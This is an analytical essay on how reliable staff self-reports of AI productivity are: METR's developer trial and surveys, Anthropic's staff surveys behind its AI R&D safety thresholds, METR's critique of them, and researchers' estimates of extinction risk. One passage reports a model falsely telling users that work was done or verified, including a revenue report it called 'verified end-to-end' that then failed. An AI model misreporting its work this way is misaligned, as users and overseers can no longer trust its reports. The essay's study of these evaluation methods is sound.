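A study like this usually takes someone one to three months of work, so a lab could not easily repeat it for every release. But the lab could use the data for a small test of whether experts' accuracy carries over to worse events. It would set the weights using questions about minor incidents, then check whether the weighted forecast beat a plain average on more serious ones. If the weights no longer helped, the lab would have little reason to trust them for anything worse.

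## Developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up

In 2025 METR tested programmers' estimates of how much AI helped them, and on average the programmers were wrong even about whether it was saving them time. They had no evident reason to mislead anyone. Lab employees could make the same mistake, even though their estimates of how much a model helps them ought to be among the most reliable answers a lab can collect, since they know their own work far better than the odds of a catastrophe.

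### A trial with 16 programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Between February and June 2025, they completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, each taking about two hours. METR paid them $150 an hour.

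Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether she could use AI. If so, she could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. At the end of the study, the developers estimated how much AI had changed the time they needed. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result, and paid them more for more accurate predictions.

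| | Effect of AI on time needed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers expected to take 46 minutes with it and later believed they had taken 48, but they actually took about 71.

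The slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Even at 2%, the estimate developers gave afterwards would be 22 percentage points too favourable.

The measured result also depends on the developers' own reports of their working time. But they were reporting hours they had just worked, usually with a screen recording running. To estimate the effect of AI, they had to imagine doing tasks without AI that they had done with it, or the reverse. They were fairly good at forecasting how long a task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so ordinary experience does little to correct a wrong belief about the difference.

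It is unlikely that the developers deliberately slanted their estimates. They were working on their own projects, and METR had no AI tool to sell them. The experts had a financial reason to be accurate, and their estimates were even further off. The question was also fairly plain, since it asked about time. Honest error is therefore the best explanation, and weeks of using AI had barely reduced it.

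### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five of them, evidence against six, and nothing clear on the other ten. The five were:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They knew their projects very well, so there was less for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complex, with more than a million lines of code on average.
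- The AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work.
- The models lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

Optimism belongs on the list of possible causes because the developers could choose not to use AI. Someone who knew which tasks AI would slow down would have done those by hand and lost no time. However, the researchers warn that they had too little data to be confident about any single cause.

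Some developers found work with AI less tiring, which is one of the unclear causes of the slowdown. It might also explain why they didn't notice the slowdown, since an easier task may feel quicker. In the recordings, developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for output and reviewing it. They also spent somewhat more time doing nothing visible.

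The researchers found little sign that the experiment itself had caused the result. They found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. But the 16 developers were an unusual sample because they worked on mature projects they knew very well, and the researchers say AI may well have helped with new projects or unfamiliar code. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, although developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.

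### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the data had become unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

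The developers who did take part chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

A study can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't change the rest. AI saves her 20% of her time overall. If she withholds three of those four tasks from the study, the researchers see seven tasks and a saving of only 7%.

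The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect, but METR (2026) thinks the figures are probably lower bounds on the speedup because of the missing people and tasks. Working time had also become harder to record, since some developers did something else while an AI agent worked.

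The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so it is not an estimate of AI's effect today. By February 2026, METR thought developers were probably getting more of a speedup from AI than a year earlier, though it had only very weak evidence of how much.

Developers who turned down $50 an hour to avoid working without AI revealed a fairly strong preference for the tools, but their choice doesn't show that the tools save them time. One of the original developers explained their hesitation to take part again by saying "I really like using AI!", which could also be true of someone whom AI slows down.

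The first trial also doesn't provide a correction for newer estimates, because its developers' error can be expressed in two ways that give different corrections, and nobody knows whether either applies to a newer estimate. Suppose a developer now says that AI makes her three times as fast, which means she needs 67% less time. The developers in the trial overestimated their time savings by 39 percentage points, and subtracting that from her figure leaves a saving of 28%, or about 1.4 times as fast. They also overstated their speed by a factor of 1.5, and dividing her estimate by that makes her twice as fast.

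### Speed and value

AI companies often use "uplift" to mean how much more a worker gets done with AI than without it. That gain can be in speed or in value, and the two can be very different. METR tried to separate them in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers.

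The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. On three questions about how much AI multiplied the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 36 of them as she always has, and uses AI for the other four to build a website that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 156 hours, so her gain in speed is

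(36 + 120) / 40 = 3.9.

But without AI she would never have built the website. If it is worth as much as four hours of her ordinary work, the value of her week hasn't changed. If it is worth twice that, her week is 1.1 times as valuable.

Gains in speed can also understate gains in value, for example when AI lets someone do important work they couldn't have done without it. But METR generally expects speed gains to be larger than value gains, because people take on tasks that AI has made faster. Value is closer to what a lab needs to know about its research, but it is harder for respondents to judge. Two of the three questions about value were meant to get roughly equivalent answers, but the results still differed noticeably.

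Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and would multiply it by 2.5 in March 2027. March 2025 was in the middle of the original trial, when AI was slowing METR's developers down. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but no measurement supports the 1.3 estimate.

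### Who gave the highest and lowest answers

METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR offers four explanations. Its staff may know about the earlier trial and correct their estimates towards the truth, or they may overcorrect. AI may help less with their kind of work, or they may have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

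Two more explanations seem possible. METR is known for showing that people overestimate how much AI helps them, so its staff may see a modest answer as the approved one. Non-response bias may also contribute. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, even though it paid about 70% of participants, $200 on average. The response rate among its staff and their contacts was far higher. Enthusiasts may be more likely to answer a stranger's email about AI tools, which would raise the outsiders' average.

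METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions.

| What METR concluded | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Public work showed that the gain was overstated | 2 |
| The described uses of AI did not fit what agents seemed able to do | 2 |
| Agents were doing an impressive amount of work, but the gain was probably in speed or quantity | 1 |
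| Too little information to judge | 2 |

METR did not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of them. The reviewers relied on their own impressions, and seven extreme answers out of 349 hardly affect a median. Still, a company could easily run this kind of check on its own staff because it can see their work.

### What workers would pay to keep AI

In a stated-preference question, METR also asked what respondents would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary. If AI really doubles the value of someone's work, we might expect them to give up a lot to keep it, and METR considers the answers broadly consistent with the reported gains.

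The paper describes this evidence as weak, however. The respondents' salaries were unknown, so an AI model estimated them from each person's employer and location. The answers also varied enormously, and some people offered more than their entire estimated pay.

A more basic problem is that employees don't receive most of the value they produce. Suppose AI doubles the output of an engineer who earns $10,000 a month. Her employer gets the extra output, while she may only get easier work. Her offer of $2,900 for the tools could then be far below what they are worth to the company. But no money changed hands, so hypothetical bias may also have inflated her offer.

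METR suggests giving respondents a real chance of losing access to AI for a month, so that their answers have consequences. It also suggests asking employers what they would pay, and asking workers about other useful tools. If an engineer would give up 29% of her salary to keep AI but 40% to keep her calendar, we couldn't infer much about productivity from either figure.

### Anthropic's survey of its staff

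In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work and being 50% more productive because of it. They recalled these figures being 28% and 20% a year earlier. One in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

Unlike METR's developers, these respondents work for the company that makes the tool, so some may have wanted to praise it. Even candid answers could overstate the gain in value, because some of the added output may be worth less than ordinary work. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, including some "nice-to-have" tools such as interactive dashboards, would not have been done otherwise. That is about 16% of all their work. If output has risen from 100 units to 150, roughly 24 of those units are new tasks. If the new tasks are worth half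 as much as ordinary work, value has risen by 38%, and if they are worth nothing, it has risen by 26%.

Anthropic cites a second measure that roughly agrees with the survey. When its engineers adopted Claude Code, its AI programming tool, the number of finished code changes each engineer added per day rose by 67%. This figure records conduct, but it is a poor measure of productivity because people can split the same work into more changes. Counting output can even hide a slowdown. In METR's trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the work would take, but they still took longer to finish.

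Anthropic also argues that AI slowed METR's developers in the trial on the kinds of task that its own staff say they don't give to Claude, such as those that require a lot of background knowledge. Its staff may have learned which tasks to give it. But METR's developers were also free to do such tasks by hand, and in the labelled recordings they used AI on about 84% of the tasks where they were allowed to. Anthropic's survey does not test whether its staff choose tasks any better.

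METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues' gains. A manager who sees several people's finished work may judge its value better than they do. But she may have a budget to defend, and at NASA the managers' estimates were much less accurate than the engineers'.

### Estimates of one lab's acceleration

Forecasters have used these self-reports to predict when AI will take over AI research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based one of its methods on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported coding speedup from AI had risen from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) subtracts 1 from each figure to measure the gain, which grew from 0.25 to 3, or about 3.6 doublings. Lifland and colleagues accept that staff probably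 overestimate how much AI speeds them up, but argue that this matters little for the growth rate unless the bias has been increasing.

The effect of overstatement on the number of doublings depends on whether staff inflate the gain or the speed by a constant factor. If they always report twice the real gain (the speed multiple minus 1), the real gains are 0.125 and 1.5, which is still 3.6 doublings. If they always overstate their speed by a factor of 1.5, as METR's developers did, the real speeds are 0.83 and 2.7 times. The starting gain is then negative, meaning AI was slowing them down, so the number of doublings can't be calculated. Starting instead from the 1.5 times that Anthropic's staff reported in August 2025 would give only 2.6 doublings.

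The group's next update relied much less on self-report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their most important source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The forecasters inferred that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7.

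The doubling comes mainly from test scores. METR used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It also had data on computing power and staffing, as well as employee surveys and about 15 interviews, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

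Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so outsiders can't tell how much the 80% figure depends on what staff told the researchers.

Lifland and colleagues extended the trend in self-reported gains as a side calculation and got a date in mid-2028, later than most of their other methods gave. They warn that self-reports may be too optimistic.

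Doubling overall progress would require a much larger gain for individual researchers, because progress also depends on computing power. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, estimates that gain in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

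This is the best support so far for staff estimates of their own gains, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. If labour matters twice as much as computing power, the range falls from 4–9 to 2.8–5.2. Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain.

Outsiders can also be too sceptical. Lifland and colleagues cited a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI was multiplying research labour by 1.7, at a time when Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in coding. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is well above that range, although METR would not rule out 1.3.

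## Anthropic's staff surveys in its safety decisions

Anthropic's policy requires extra safety work for a model that can replace its staff. Whether a model can do this therefore matters more at Anthropic than how much AI speeds staff up, since a lab that overestimates the speedup may only plan its research badly. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could replace staff.

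### Why Anthropic turned to a survey

Anthropic's policy at the time included a capability threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanied the model, explains that the model would have to handle long projects reliably, not just do most of such a researcher's short tasks.

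Anthropic had built automated research tests as an early warning. A model that failed them could hardly do a researcher's job, so failing meant that it hadn't reached the threshold. Opus 4.6 passed most of them, but passing doesn't show that a model can do the whole job. In one test, it made a piece of low-level code run 427 times as fast. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved this result with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work). With the standard scaffold, it managed less than half that speedup. A better scaffold might therefore greatly improve the performance of a model that Anthropic had already trained.

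Anthropic had also surveyed staff about earlier models, but had focused on the heaviest users of Claude. With Opus 4.5, it warned that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". It also promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model that surpassed Opus 4.5, whatever it concluded about the threshold. The policy required such a report only for models over the threshold. Anthropic had been similarly cautious with Claude Opus 4, when it was unsure whether the model had crossed a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

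The policy's other requirement, a security standard, was already in place for Opus 4.6, so the survey had little effect on the model's safeguards. It had more effect on what Anthropic told the public, because the company relied on it in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

### The first answers and the final count

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also recruited survey participants from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. It reasoned that the heaviest users' work might be unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people need substantial experience with a model to judge it. Anthropic asked participants whether there was a more than 50% chance that, with better scaffolding and tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

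| First answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely with three months of improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would indicate that a model was over the threshold. It broadly expected such a model to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all kinds of internal work, and five out of 16 could arguably count as many.

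Anthropic then contacted those five people. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or saying that it made them only slightly more productive. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company reported the final result as 0 of 16.

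The inconsistencies are a good reason to doubt the first answers. Someone who thinks a model can't complete a week's work with help can hardly believe it could do a colleague's job without help. Publishing "five of 16" without checking would also have been misleading.

The other results were less reassuring than the zero. Respondents reported productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some said the model sometimes did a week of entry-level work in less than a day with some hand-holding. Others thought it would already be close to the threshold with powerful enough scaffolding. That is consistent with the zero only if such scaffolding was more than three months away. Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models to cross the threshold soon.

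### METR's objections

METR (2026) published its review of the Risk Report's argument in May. Anthropic had shown METR the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations. METR rated each objection by how much uncertainty it added and found none serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

| Objection to the survey | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer was "<50% chance" | Significant |
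| Staff may be badly calibrated about AI's effect on their work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk | Minor |
| The title, introduction and a table label may have influenced answers | Minor |
| There were only 16 respondents | Minor |
| The survey said "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the Risk Report left out "modest" | Minor |

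The first objection is the most damaging. If all 16 respondents had believed there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague within three months, the survey would still have shown 0 of 16 saying yes, though few people would call a 40% chance low. The survey measured the share of staff who said yes, which differs from the probability that the model can do the job, and surveying more people would not remove this difference.

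The sample was also too small to show what staff in general thought. If a share s of all technical staff would say yes, the chance that 16 randomly chosen people all say no is

(1 − s)¹⁶.

If 17% of staff would say yes, there is still a 5% chance that all 16 respondents would say no. Even a genuine 0 of 16 is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to 17% of staff saying yes. The calculation assumes random selection and independent answers, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. To bring the limit down to 5%, Anthropic would have needed 59 people, all answering no. It could have asked that many, since it had surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their work in August 2025.

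METR's doubts about calibration came from its own trial, in which developers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. It was especially sceptical that people could judge how much more a model they had barely used might do with better tools. Anthropic recruited beyond its heaviest users, which made the sample more representative but probably less experienced. METR asked Anthropic to describe in future what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

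The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for its tiers of safeguards. Staff read at the start of the form that it was one of the company's main inputs on "ruling out or in" the next level, so anyone who cared about the result had a reason to slant their answers. METR thought it plausible that the title and introduction nudged people towards ruling the level out. The effect could also have gone the other way, since a worried employee could use the same information to push for ruling it in.

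The label on the table containing the key question was more clearly one-sided. It referred to abilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so someone filling in the table would be looking for things the model can't do. Nobody knows how much the label affected the answers.

### Rechecking only the yeses

METR worried that the five employees might have felt more pressure to imply low risk in a conversation than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries, which is presumably why it called the problem minor. But selective follow-up distorts the count even if nobody feels pressured.

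Suppose four of the 16 really think the answer is yes, and a quarter of all answers are mistaken, so that one of the four says no and three of the other 12 say yes.

| | Yeses from the four who mean yes | Yeses from the 12 who mean no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After rechecking only the yeses | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| After rechecking everyone | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In this example, the partial recheck changes the count from six to three, which is closer to the correct count of four. But it can correct only mistaken yes answers, so the final count can never be too high, and it will be too low whenever someone who means yes has said no. A company worried about missing a dangerous ability would rather the count be too high than too low.

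If Anthropic was right that none of the five meant yes, almost a third of its respondents had misunderstood the question or answered it too quickly. Some of the other 11 may have misunderstood or rushed it too. Anthropic could have checked by talking to those 11 as well, or by following up with anyone whose answers were inconsistent, whichever way they had voted. In its own survey of technical workers, METR (2026) looked for anomalies throughout and judged that 3% of respondents had given answers bad enough to exclude.

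The final count of zero was also wrong, because one of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that the accurate summary was 15 noes and one missing answer, and it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report. If the missing answer had been a yes, up to 26% of staff could have agreed, instead of up to 17%. The difference is modest, but Anthropic had presented the result as unanimous.

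### Right conclusion, weak evidence

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument because, as METR pointed out, AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing anyone. For example, it could write all the code and run all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

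METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report. The survey's answer was probably correct, but the survey provided little reason to believe it.

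Anthropic did not have public users' experience to draw on when it released the model. It can survey staff before a release, which is a reason to improve the survey. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting staff write any percentage. It also wanted a larger sample and neutral wording. In addition to the survey, it suggested tracking measures that could reveal faster progress earlier, such as the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and its spending on research.

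Letting respondents give any percentage would fix the worst fault with almost no extra effort. Anthropic could also have asked each person to describe a project that the model would fail at. The answers would have shown whether respondents had the right threshold in mind, without a second conversation with only some of them.

Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review, which included these criticisms, and a right to redact sensitive passages, but it used neither.

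### A stronger model and similar answers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it gave only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. For the model's *System Card* (2026), the company surveyed 18 people. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding.

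This time Anthropic published the first answers without questioning anyone further. It suspected that a "clarifying dialogue" would have lowered the numbers, as it had in February. But in February Anthropic had rechecked only the "yes" answers, so the number of them could not have risen.

Five of 16 people had given a worrying answer about Opus 4.6, and five of 18 did so about Mythos Preview. The share did not grow, which is odd given how much the model had improved. The samples are small enough for chance to explain this, and they may have included different people. The answers are also not quite comparable, because February's question asked about a probability above 50%, so someone who thought it was exactly 50% should have said no. If only answers clearly above 50% are counted, the number fell from five to one. With so few people and a changing question, the survey could not show whether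 staff thought the threshold was getting closer.

The threshold had also changed. Under a new version of the policy, a model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. A model that can't replace a beginner can't replace the whole staff, so a no in the survey was still relevant to the first condition. It was much less relevant to the second, since a model could double the pace without fully replacing anyone. Anthropic thought this unlikely unless the model had very broad abilities or extreme strengths in a few core areas.

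The survey was no longer the main evidence. Anthropic relied mostly on its extensive daily use of the model. After talking to employees and watching their work, the official in charge of the policy judged that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes reports from internal users as "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

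Anthropic also relied on staff testimony to interpret its benchmark results. By its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the record into earlier and later periods. Anthropic considered whether AI was already speeding up research and concluded that it wasn't, mainly because the people behind the recent advances said in interviews that the older models available to them had given no significant help. These staff knew the work best, but researchers may prefer to credit their own ideas. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail than it could publish.

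Anthropic also looked into several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it first seemed or of a different kind. As in February, Anthropic checked only the claims that made the model look more capable, but this time it acknowledged that doing so introduced some selection bias.

### What the fourfold gain meant

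In a separate survey, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI help. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large answers, was about 4x. Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously and that the figure matched the company's experience.

Ryan Greenblatt objected, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that Anthropic had not explained what the figure meant. He described several possibilities, which are easier to compare for a company with 100 researchers:

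- The company would do equally well if its researchers had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- It would do equally well with 400 similar researchers and no AI.
- Its researchers would take four times as long to repeat last week's work without AI.

The first gain is much more valuable than the second, because 400 people have to coordinate and some work can't be divided. The third may be the least valuable, because it measures speed rather than value. If respondents read the question differently, averaging their answers wouldn't make sense.

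Greenblatt used the first meaning and guessed that the true figure was about 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering work alone. He had low confidence in both. If he came to believe the true figure was 4, he would shorten his median forecast for AI that can automate coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

His model shows why the definition matters for the threshold. He assumes that improvements in algorithms depend on how fast researchers work, L, and on the computing power available for experiments, C:

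progress in algorithms = L^0.55 × C^0.45.

Greenblatt also assumes that algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. If researchers work four times as fast with the same computing power, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast, and overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. He is unsure about the exponents and finds a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, a range over which the results change a great deal.

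| Exponent for labour | Overall progress when staff are 4 times as fast | Staff speed needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

With the highest exponent in Greenblatt's range, a true fourfold gain would already have doubled the pace of progress, which was Anthropic's own example of crossing the threshold. Anthropic put the effect below a doubling and estimated that a doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40. In Greenblatt's model, researchers who worked 40 times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of about 5. For them to only double it, the exponent would have to be about 0.25, just outside his range. So Anthropic either had a very different model of research or did not interpret its survey as Greenblatt did, and readers could not tell which.

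Later evidence has not settled the size of the gain. Anthropic reported that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, used this figure in July to estimate how much coding agents had increased researchers' effective output. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, the increase was more than twofold in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree. The State of AI reports that Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

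Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people had spent on it, or to say so if it did not think the survey meant much. He would prefer an outside organisation to run such surveys in the same way at every AI company. He cared less about a representative sample than about finding employees who understood the different kinds of gain and were interested in forecasting. Such people would be less likely to confuse speed with value, but they might share the same errors, and their views would not show what most staff experience. A lab could ask both groups the same defined question and publish the results separately.

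### From surveys to daily use

Anthropic's later safety reports rely less on questionnaires. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released that June, gives no survey result on replacing researchers. (Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards.) Anthropic's main evidence was again daily use, supported by the trend in its capability index and by internal measures that it mostly kept private. Those measures included direct estimates of productivity, which may still have drawn partly on staff opinion.

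Anthropic supported its impressions with a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In 41 of them, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case it told a user that a rebuilt revenue report was "verified end-to-end", but the report failed as soon as the user ran it.

These records show conduct, so they avoid some of the problems of asking people for an overall verdict. But Anthropic used Claude to find the errors and did not publish a matching count for human researchers, so it is unclear whether a new employee would do better or worse than a false report in about 2% of uses.

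In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5 (Opus 5 *System Card*, 2026). In its August Risk Report, the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. Its most concrete tests no longer distinguished between models, and it saw early signs that research might be accelerating.

In September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are again one model with different safeguards. Daily use was still the most significant factor. On the index, the new model followed roughly the same trend as its recent predecessors, which Anthropic took as a sign that progress was not speeding up further.

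The third piece of evidence was CoBench, an internal benchmark based on real problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved. The model receives the company's code, logs and messages from a past moment and must find the cause of the problem. Another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

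CoBench is less subjective than a survey because the right answers are already known. But it covers only part of a researcher's job, and Anthropic chose the 85% mark by judgement. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested the benchmark might be at fault, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations. That may be right, but it means Anthropic was using staff impressions to judge the test as well as the model.

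METR, whose outside assessment appears in the same card, thought Mythos 5.1 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview with one member of Anthropic's staff and a few tests of its own. It also suspected that staff had overestimated their productivity gains in the Mythos Preview survey, though it did not examine Anthropic's method or offer another figure.

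Most of METR's objections to the February survey do not apply to a judgement based on daily use, but only because Anthropic publishes much less about how it makes such a judgement. There is no list of questions to check for leading wording and no count of answers to correct. METR found the miscounted answer because Anthropic had shown it how the survey worked. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an external review of the August Risk Report but had not, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

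## What lab staff say about extinction risk and what they do

Anthropic surveyed its staff about what its models could do, but not about how likely AI was to kill everyone. Lab employees have given their views on extinction in small surveys by outside researchers and, in September 2026, in a series of public statements under their own names. Most of those who issued these warnings still worked at the labs, which invites the objection that they can't really believe what they say.

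### Surveys of people who work on AI risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers are unusually pessimistic about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university research centres passed the questions on to colleagues. Forty-four people (38%) replied.

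Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. Both questions cover more than extinction, since a future could fall far short of its potential with everyone still alive. One respondent answered about 2% to both, and another answered 98% and 96%.

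The answers about AI systems not doing what people intended varied greatly by employer.

| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who named an employer other than MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| People who named no employer | 45% | 35% |

Only 27 people named an employer, so the OpenAI figures come from a small group. Five of the 27 worked at MIRI and none at DeepMind. Excluding the MIRI staff would lower the overall mean only from about 40% to 35%.

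Bensinger suspected that his own views had affected the answers. Many respondents knew that he thought the risk was high, and some had followed the online argument that prompted the survey. He removed names before publishing the answers, so at least some respondents had given him their names.

Other researchers ran a survey at about the same time and got lower figures. Their 75 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. These estimates included deliberate misuse of AI, which should have made them higher than those in Bensinger's survey. But only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, and the researchers had not invited OpenAI or DeepMind staff. They had also asked people to choose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. The gap between the surveys therefore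 does not show how much Bensinger's reputation affected the answers to his. If it did raise them, they were still lower than he expected. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would answer his first question with more than 10%, and 58% did.

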